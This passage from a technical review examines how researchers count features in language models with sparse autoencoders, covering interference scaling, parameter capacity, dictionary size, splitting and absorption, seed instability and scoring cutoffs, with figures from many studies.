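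When the network represented all the features, its loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because the average squared overlap between feature directions also falls as 1/m. The more common features, up to about m²/2 of them, had small overlaps close to the Welch bound, and the rest overlapped more. If frequencies fell very steeply with rank, these rarer features accounted for most of the loss, and it no longer fell as 1/m.

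Liu and colleagues then examined the output heads of open language models from four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head is the matrix that turns the final activation vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has one direction in this matrix, and the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They also fitted the models' losses with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α. The best-fitting α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy network predicts. With this exponent, doubling the width reduces the second term by about 47 percent.

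This supports the idea that interference limits language models, but it provides little evidence about the features that sparse autoencoders are used to find. The analysis treats tokens as features and covers only the output head, whereas autoencoders are usually used to find broader properties of the text in intermediate layers. The wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider its mechanism unproven.

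Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the effects of width, depth and training time by giving each its own term in an equation for the loss. The equation fits the Pythia models, though they cover too few sizes to reveal much about width, and it fits the larger set of Chinchilla models better. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between model size and training data, then under the theory half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Even a small model built this way would therefore lose more from limited training than from limited width. But the main fits set the exponents in advance, so they test whether the data are compatible with the theory and don't rule out other explanations.

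Sarkar and Deka (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*. They trained five student models to imitate the predictions of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. All five had the same depth and training procedure. The loss in the table measures how far each student's predictions were from the original model's, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Student width | Parameters | Loss per token (nats) |
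|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka attribute the rising loss to dropped features. Their sparse autoencoder for the original model had 28,665 live latents, of which 218 were active on average. Putting these numbers into k ln(n/k) gives a critical width of 1,065, and their theory implies that the student of width 128 lost about 25,000 features. However, the autoencoder had only 32,768 latents, which capped the number of features it could find. Sarkar and Deka inferred the missing features from the formula and did not look for them in the students. The student as wide as the original still had a loss of 0.586, although the theory predicts almost no loss from dropped features at that width.

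Simple linear classifiers were used to detect six broad properties in the students' activations, such as whether a text was French, legal or about sports. Even at width 128, their accuracy changed by only 1.27 percentage points on average. Broad, common features survived severe compression, which fits the toy model's prediction that rare features go first. None of the six properties was rare, so this tests only part of the prediction. The narrowest student also had less than a twentieth of the original's parameters, so its loss could come from having too few weights as well as too little width.

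### Limits set by the number of parameters

A model's width determines the size of its activation vector, but its weights have to store everything it has learned. Researchers measure the weights' capacity in bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer came from fixed lists and together contained about 47 bits. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter over a wide range of widths and depths, or one biography, not counting the name, for about every 23 parameters.

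The figure depended strongly on the training data. When models saw each fact 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. With the same number of exposures, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge when seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than the standard models, although they used 8.8 percent of their parameters on each token.

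Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much shorter an encoding of each sequence became with the help of the trained model's predictions. As they increased the amount of data, the total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their smaller networks also help to separate width from parameter count:

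| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.47 million | 1.7 million | 3.65 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.86 million | 7.2 million | 3.89 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.12 million | 8.5 million | 4.01 |

The two networks of width 128 differ more than fourfold in how much they stored. The eight-layer one stored nearly as much as a network twice as wide with a similar number of parameters. The number of parameters therefore matters far more than width for how much data a network can memorize.

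Newer measurements of how many bits a model memorizes per parameter disagree. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 for small transformers that memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, in this case Qwen2.5-1.5B. That figure is a lower bound because training was short. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that earlier figures apply only to particular dataset sizes. In most of these experiments, the total amount memorized grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the bits per parameter depend on the task and the training.

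At 2 bits per parameter, the two Qwen models of width 2,048 mentioned earlier could store about 3.4 billion bits (1.7 billion parameters) and 60 billion bits (30 billion parameters). These figures can't be converted into feature counts, because a single feature for French text can contribute to many predictions, and a single fact can draw on many features that also serve other purposes. But Adler and Shavit's bound suggests that a model may run out of parameters for new features while its activation vector still has room for them.

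### Signs of a capacity limit

A model that is too small should keep common features and lose rare ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that added tasks to the training data at controlled frequencies. For common tasks, models of all sizes followed nearly the same learning curve once they had reached the same general language-modelling loss. When only one example of a task appeared per training batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while larger ones continued to improve.

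Knowledge tests show a similar pattern in finished models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 open models factual questions from seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 percent of the variation between models. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the result better than the number used per token. But too little training also affects rare facts first, because the model sees them less often. The plateaus in the experiment with added tasks are stronger evidence of a capacity limit, because a model that only needed more training should have kept improving.

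Greater overlap between feature directions is another sign, but it shows how much blurring to expect, not whether the model has dropped anything. Guo and colleagues found average squared overlaps of about 1/m even in toy networks that represented every feature. Overlap is also hard to measure in a language model because researchers have only the autoencoder's latents. Two latents may point in similar directions because they split one feature, not because the model has crowded two features together.

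Finally, features should become harder to read when many others are active, and this should happen sooner in a narrow model. Typical interference is about √(k/m) for k active features in a model of width m, so a model with a quarter of the width reaches the same interference with a quarter as many active features. This sign can distinguish a blurred feature, which remains readable on tokens where little else is active, from a dropped one, which is unreadable everywhere.

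*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable effect in behaviour. Models had to recall the value assigned to one of many variables in a text, and recall collapsed when there were too many variables. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of variables they could handle grew as the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so doubling the parameters multiplied that number by about 1.8. Either interference between features or a failure to locate the right assignment in the text could cause such a collapse.

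## What happens to the count when the autoencoder's dictionary grows?

A low feature count may mean only that the autoencoder was too small. Researchers test this by training dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations from one language model, so any change in the count comes from the autoencoder rather than the language model. A larger dictionary can add latents for features that a smaller one missed, but it can also split features that the smaller one had already found.

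### Reconstruction error and its floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted an equation to their reconstruction error. The error is a fraction of what remains if one always predicts the average activation vector. For a dictionary of size D with k active latents, the equation is

L(D, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln D − 0.042 ln k · ln D) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

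For a fixed k, the first term falls as a power of D. The second term doesn't depend on D at all, so it acts as a floor. Putting numbers into the equation gives these errors:

| Dictionary size (D) | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11 percent of the error above the floor at k = 32, and about 14 percent at k = 128. The curve stays smooth as the dictionary size D passes the number of features in the model, so it can't be used to find that number. The curve applies only while k is far below the model width m, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches m.

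Even very large dictionaries leave a lot out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. They also warn that a lower error doesn't prove the latents are better, since having more latents to choose from makes a low error easier to reach.

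The floor has no agreed explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which an autoencoder can hardly compress. They extrapolated the floor from the autoencoder sizes they trained, and it can't be an absolute limit, since an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every vector.

Curvature is another possible cause. Any k latents can only produce vectors in a flat space of k dimensions. If a model arranges a property along a curved surface, each flat piece matches the surface only near one point. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of the equation without a floor to each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope collection. Larger dictionaries helped much more at some layers than at others, and the curvature of the activations predicted these differences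 better than the layer's depth did.

In real layers, curvature tends to rise with the number of dimensions along which the activations vary, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary each independently. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how quickly the error fell, while curvature explained 9 percent. For the error remaining at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51 percent and the number of dimensions 23 percent. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

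Only six of the 68 Gemma layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate the floor in reconstruction error, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether it would persist with an unlimited dictionary. Still, error that remains as the dictionary grows may come from the shape of features the autoencoder has already found rather than from missing features.

### Common concepts get latents first

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered particular concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

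Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. Yet the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The test could have missed latents that fired weakly, but Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model contains many more features than they found.

Among 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how often it occurred in text. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. Excluding dead latents, that is roughly one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one per 2.7 million for the middle one and one per 12 million for the largest. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens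 would need about a billion live latents for an even chance of having its own.

The same rule would affect the comparison between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionaries had about 7,200 and 32,000 live latents. If the rule holds at such small sizes, which is a large extrapolation, Qwen's dictionary would mostly miss concepts rarer than one in 7,200 tokens, and Llama's would mostly miss those rarer than one in 32,000. The smaller dictionary would then produce a lower count even if both models represented the same concepts.

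The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. They also can't tell whether a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's matters, because they trained the autoencoders on a very similar mixture of text to the model's. A rare concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder seldom saw it, or because the model itself represents it weakly.

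Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use a simple model to explain the preference for common concepts. The model assumes that every feature is either on or off and that one latent is enough to reconstruct it. Giving a latent to a feature reduces the average error in proportion to the feature's frequency. The best use of D latents is therefore to cover the D most common features, and each additional latent covers the next most common one.

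This changes if some features are manifolds, which vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, additional latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. The training loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents represented the circle. An autoencoder may therefore reduce its loss more by adding latents to a common manifold than by using one for a rare feature.

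The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss from a feature with j latents be proportional to j^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to D. If β is smaller, it grows only as

D^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to keep the count low. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents covered tiny parts of the manifold, and a test that checks only whether a latent responds to something specific might count them all as clean.

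It is unclear whether this happens in language models. The circle had a fixed radius, but real features also vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Latents that divide up one manifold should point in almost the same direction, but few latents did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined. In the one dictionary where they looked more closely at latents with a near-duplicate, the duplicate was always dead. These results count against the worst case, although they consider the question unresolved.

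### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the smallest had nothing similar nearby. The San Francisco and earthquake latents count equally toward the total number of features, but only the earthquake latents clearly respond to a subject that the smallest dictionary missed.

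Feature absorption causes a broad latent to miss some examples of its concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once another latent specializes in that name. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short".

Absorption occurs because it makes the latents sparser without making the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose "Lily" activates two of the model's features, "female name" and "Lily", each at strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature must use both, for a total activation of 2. If the Lily latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same vector alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces an L1 penalty, and in a TopK autoencoder it frees one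 of the k places for another latent.

Shi and colleagues note that the formal version of this argument compares only a narrow family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary always absorbs features. They report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in trained autoencoders, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. These rates measure disagreement with classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the model treats "Lily" separately from other names, a dictionary whose latent for names doesn't fire on "Lily" could be describing the model correctly.

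*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a special case of splitting. Both replace overlapping categories with categories that exclude each other, and in absorption one of these is "none of the others". Splitting raises the count, but absorption can leave it unchanged, because a latent that fires on every female name except "Lily" still responds only to female names. Detecting this gap requires testing sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity.

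### Six basic features or nine combinations

A larger dictionary can also combine features that are unrelated. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the six features have directions at right angles and are always at strength 1 when present, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

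| | Six basic latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Exact |
| Has a latent for "blue" | Yes | No |

The nine latents are sparser, and each responds to one combination of colour and shape, so the feature count rises from six to nine. But the network still represents only six features. With ten colours and ten shapes, the count would rise from 20 to 100.

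The combined latents' advantage depends on the strengths being equal. Suppose an input contains blue at strength 1 and square at strength ½. A single blue-square latent can at best reconstruct both at ¾, which leaves 10 percent of the vector's squared length unexplained. The basic latent for blue leaves 20 percent unexplained, so the combined latent is still better if the autoencoder may use only one. When two are allowed, the basic latents reconstruct the input exactly and the combined ones don't. A sparsity setting that is too strict can therefore favour combinations that a looser one would not.

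### New information in larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to distinguish new information from re-divided information. They insert a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same layer. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is novel, because it supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the rebuilt vector contains it twice. They call this second kind a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

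Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so latents in the larger dictionary are classified by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller one. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after each is scaled to length 1. For GPT-2 Small, a latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were novel compared with a dictionary of 768.

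One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it fired, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary therefore missed information that the model represents.

The 0.7 rule can misclassify latents. An equal mix of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it barely qualifies as a reconstruction latent. An equal mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. Leask and colleagues found that inserting latents below the threshold usually improved the reconstruction, so the category is useful, but 657 is not an exact count of new features.

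Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both a latent for blue and a latent for squares. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the latent directions of another autoencoder. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

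A language model given descriptions of these parts picked the right original latent from five options 73 percent of the time (guessing would give 20 percent). The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. So the Einstein latent is partly a combination of broader features, and the rest may be specific to Einstein or something the meta-SAE failed to capture.

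Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, because small dictionaries miss information and large ones contain combinations of features. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They tested two language models, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 latents.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single list of features does exist and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most k "atomic" features from a fixed list, and that the features' directions allow their strengths to be recovered. They prove that if these features occur in all combinations and with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with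 fewer latents in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active ones.

Real dictionaries are smaller than the full list and reconstruct the vectors only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle", which states that a dictionary with the right sparsity and a nearly optimal reconstruction error recovers the most common atomic features. They illustrate the reason with someone who has always seen trees beside sidewalks and invents one word for both. The word saves space until a tree appears alone, because describing it then takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful once trees and sidewalks also appear apart.

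The guarantee is weak because it covers a feature only if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the D most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only as the square root of D, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of features than the guarantee covers.

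They tested the theory by training TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they matched latents by which texts activated them instead, the share was 60 percent for one model and 66 percent for the other. More common features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions.

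The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples of this among latents for the first letters of a text. The table shows how often the best latent for the letter "a" fired on texts with four two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary size | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
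| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the smallest dictionary, one latent covered all four beginnings. In the middle one, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the direction for "a", and the general latent stopped firing on most of those texts. Peng and colleagues call these mixed directions "molecules". The largest dictionary had both a general latent and specific ones.

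However, the largest dictionary also had more active latents per text, 128 versus 32 in the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the general latent no longer disappeared. In this case, the splitting came mainly from an overly strict sparsity setting, as in the example with colours and shapes.

The two groups' measurements are largely compatible. Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is new, while Peng and colleagues measured how much of a smaller dictionary survives in a larger one. A larger dictionary can keep most of the smaller one's latents and still contain many combinations. The two groups disagree about whether combinations disappear with enough latents and the right sparsity. The GPT-2 dictionaries used only 35 to 44 active latents per token, which may have been too few, but nobody knows the right number for that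 model.

The results from embedding models don't settle this for language models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Their theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary, and low reconstruction error may not be enough to recover the right features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports training 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered every feature, and most of their latents matched no true feature. The evidence that common features persist is therefore stronger than the evidence that a large enough dictionary will eventually include every feature.

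### What a plateau would show

GPT-2 Small shows why an autoencoder may not have found everything in a model even if the feature count stops rising as the dictionary grows. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four models facts about invented authors. They then suppressed the latents most specific to one author and compared the damage to the model's knowledge of that author with the damage to its knowledge of the others. A higher ratio of the first to the second means that the latents separate the authors better.

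| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 2.34 | 1.08 |
| About 16,000 | 2.17 | 4.32 |
| About 64,000 | 2.03 | 5.52 |

Larger dictionaries did not improve the result for the invented authors in GPT-2 Small, and Hatua and colleagues suggest that they help only when a model contains structure that can be separated. But other measures on GPT-2 Small kept improving. As Leask and colleagues increased the dictionary from 768 to 98,304 latents, reconstruction error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14. Gao and colleagues tested how well single latents could detect 61 known properties of text, and larger dictionaries generally did better. The flat result for the invented authors therefore doesn't show that a dictionary of 4,000 latents had found all of the model's features.

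A plateau can also depend on the sparsity setting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a test on a small network trained on three logical tasks, whose simplicity limited the number of meaningful features. The test measured an effective feature count, which gives more weight to latents with a larger share of the total activation. With a moderate or strong L1 penalty, this count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising because the autoencoder split features arbitrarily. An extreme penalty suppressed the features altogether. Because the count gives little weight to rare latents, it could also level off while an autoencoder was still finding rare features.

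Too strict a sparsity setting caused splitting in the embedding models, while too weak a penalty caused it in this small network. The results don't contradict each other, because the autoencoders and the measures differed, but a plateau at one sparsity setting is little evidence that the count will plateau at another.

The size of the increase also affects the count. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, doubling the number of live latents only reaches concepts half as common as before. If few of the tested concepts fall in that range, the count will barely change, even if the model knows many rarer ones. A plateau is also uninformative if most of the added latents are dead, or if researchers trained the larger dictionary too briefly. Gao and colleagues found that the training data needed for GPT-4 dictionaries grew roughly as the 0.65 power of D, so each doubling of D took about 57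 percent more tokens.

A plateau in the feature count would be most convincing if it persisted over a large range of dictionary sizes and several sparsity settings, with mostly live latents and little reconstruction error left. It would show that one kind of autoencoder had found all the features it could that pass one test on one collection of text. If a small model plateaued at a lower count than a large one, dictionary size would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. But this would not prove that the small model had reached its capacity, because it could have learned fewer features due to its training, or arranged them in a way that the autoencoder can't separate.

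## How much do the training recipe, the random seed and the scoring rule change the count?

Two autoencoders with the same dictionary size, trained on the same layer of the same model, can give different feature counts. The count depends on what text the researchers used, how they enforced sparsity, which random weights they started from and what they accepted as a clean feature.

### Features missing from the training data

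An autoencoder can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. If a feature is present on each token with probability p, it is absent from U independent tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. A one-in-a-million feature therefore has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a million tokens, and a 5 percent chance of being absent from three million. The risk is higher in real text, because a rare feature may occur many times in one document and nowhere else.

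In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separate the number of distinct activation vectors from the total number processed, including repeats, because repeating a vector can improve the latents for features it contains but can't add a feature that the distinct vectors lack. They trained 96 autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, varying both numbers and the dictionary size. With 1 million distinct vectors, each repeated 128 times, dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents explained 58.0, 58.7 and 58.6 percent of the variance, so the extra latents barely increased the variance explained. With 128 million distinct vectors and no repeats, the figures were 63.9, 66.1 and 66.5 percent.

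Explained variance eventually stopped improving as the number of distinct vectors grew. The table shows the smallest number of distinct vectors that brought it within half a percentage point of the best result when the total was 1.28 billion.

| Dictionary size | Distinct vectors needed | Best explained variance, 128 million processed | Best explained variance, 1.28 billion processed |
|---|---|---|---|
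| 16,000 | 20 million | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 67.3% | 72.0% |

The requirement is roughly 1,200 distinct vectors per latent. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents adds 3.4 percentage points in the shorter runs and 6.7 in the longer ones, so short training also hides about half the benefit of a larger dictionary. If researchers use the same amount of text for a small and a large model but give the large model a larger dictionary, each latent in the larger dictionary gets less data. This shortage would tend to narrow the gap between the models rather than create it.

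Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance, not feature counts. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has an 82 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million, and losing it would barely change the explained variance. More varied data increased feature absorption for two of the three dictionary sizes they checked. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

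### The effect of the sparsity rule

Researchers can count how many features each type of autoencoder misses on artificial data, because they know which features the data contains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) placed 3,200 features at random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and was given the correct sparsity.

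When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number on each token, recovered only 3 features. When some features were thousands of times as common as others, TopK recovered 43 percent (roughly 1,400), while BatchTopK and two other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent (fewer than 300), primarily the most common ones. The choice of sparsity rule thus changed the count, but all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, so the difference could not be seen in the reconstruction error.

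The sparse-recovery scale k log(n/k) is about 102 for these features, close to the width of 100, so this was a hard test. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the directions were recoverable. The other autoencoders missed them because of how they were trained, which is a clear example of a measurement effect. This result doesn't establish that TopK is better for language models, and Korznikov and colleagues doubt that its advantage carries over.

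### Different seeds find different features

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

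By this rule, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000, shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available partner in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

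The feature count can stay the same even when the features change. If two runs each find 10,000 clean features and share 3,000 of them, together they have found 17,000. Whether this combined number is closer to the true count depends on why the runs disagree.

Pythia's smaller dictionary may explain some of its higher overlap, since increasing the dictionary size within Pythia reduced the overlap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that seeds matter less in small models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared three models using the same dictionary size of 16,384. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. The ranges in the table cover three layers of each model.

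| Model | Width | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 34–48% | 3–22% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 42–51% | 6–14% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 56–68% | 0.5–4% |

Here the largest model gave the most reproducible latents. With 65,536 latents the pattern was less clear, because the share of stable latents ranged from 32 to 63 percent across layers for Pythia and from 48 to 59 percent for Gemma. Neither set of experiments establishes a consistent effect of model size.

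The sparsity rule had a large effect here too. In one layer of GPT-2, with about 60 latents active per token, 81 percent of latents were stable with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 62 percent with JumpReLU and 52 percent with TopK. The ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance, 83 percent compared with 88 and 89 percent for the other two. Longer training made more of the TopK latents stable, but about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

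### Do unstable latents describe the same thing differently?

Gerasimov and colleagues favour the explanation that latents are unstable because each run finds the same region of activation space but divides it into different directions. An unstable latent could also be noise, or a real feature that most runs miss.

They demonstrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders reliably found the plane, but the directions they learned within it varied between runs, because a few latents can reach every point in a plane and many choices of direction work about equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes this freedom to choose directions more generally. Reordering or rescaling latents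 never changes what an autoencoder can represent, and for a group of latents that fire together, mixing their directions may change very little.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as its own. The unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than equally large groups of stable latents, but they still occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a much looser constraint than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

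Unstable latents also had less influence on the model. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Explanations of unstable latents were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

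If different runs divide the same region differently, pooling them counts the same information several times, and the 17,000 in the example is too high. If each run finds a different sample of real features, 10,000 is too low. Counting only latents that recur avoids the repetition but favours common features. This restriction need not make reconstruction much worse. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the most reproducible latents of several runs, and after brief further training it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average explanation score was slightly higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.82.

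### What counts as clean

The most common tests score a latent by how well a language model judge can predict its activity from an automatically generated explanation. In detection, the judge predicts which new passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

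Counting clean features from these scores requires a cutoff. In the Pythia dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62 and a quarter scored above 0.80. A cutoff of 0.62 would give about 24,600 clean features, and a cutoff of 0.80 about 8,200, from the same 32,768 latents.

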